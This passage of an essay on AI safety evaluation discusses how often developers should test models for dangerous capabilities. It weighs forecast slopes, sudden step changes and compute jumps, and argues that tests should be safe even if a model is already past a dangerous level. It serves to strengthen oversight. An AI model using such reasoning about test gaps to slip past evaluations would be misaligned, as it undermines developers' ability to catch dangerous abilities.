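A developer who relied on the old slope would test every five months. On the doubled slope, the model would gain nearly 12 points between tests and pass the dangerous level before anyone checked. The 42-point rate is plausible, since METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up threefold.

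The testing schedule should follow the fastest branch the developer considers plausible. The mean forecast implies a gain of about 22 points a year and a gap of nearly three months between tests, which is too long if the slope has doubled. Extra tests take money and time, but a developer that tests too rarely may find out about a dangerous ability after people have started using the model.

Calendar dates are also an imperfect guide to when to test, because a developer can greatly increase computing power or change the training method within weeks. Tests should be tied to those changes as well. They should also measure specific dangerous abilities, since a single skill can appear abruptly while a broad index rises smoothly.

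More frequent tests help with a steep slope because they measure the model partway up. They cannot do this with a true step. If one design change takes a model from 10 points below the dangerous level to 15 points above it, there is no intermediate version to test, so even a test the day before the change would show the full 10-point margin.

To guard against a step, developers need a margin larger than the biggest step they consider plausible, or safeguards strong enough to contain the new model before they know what it can do. They can test every new version before anyone uses it, but the test has to be safe even if the model is already past the limit.
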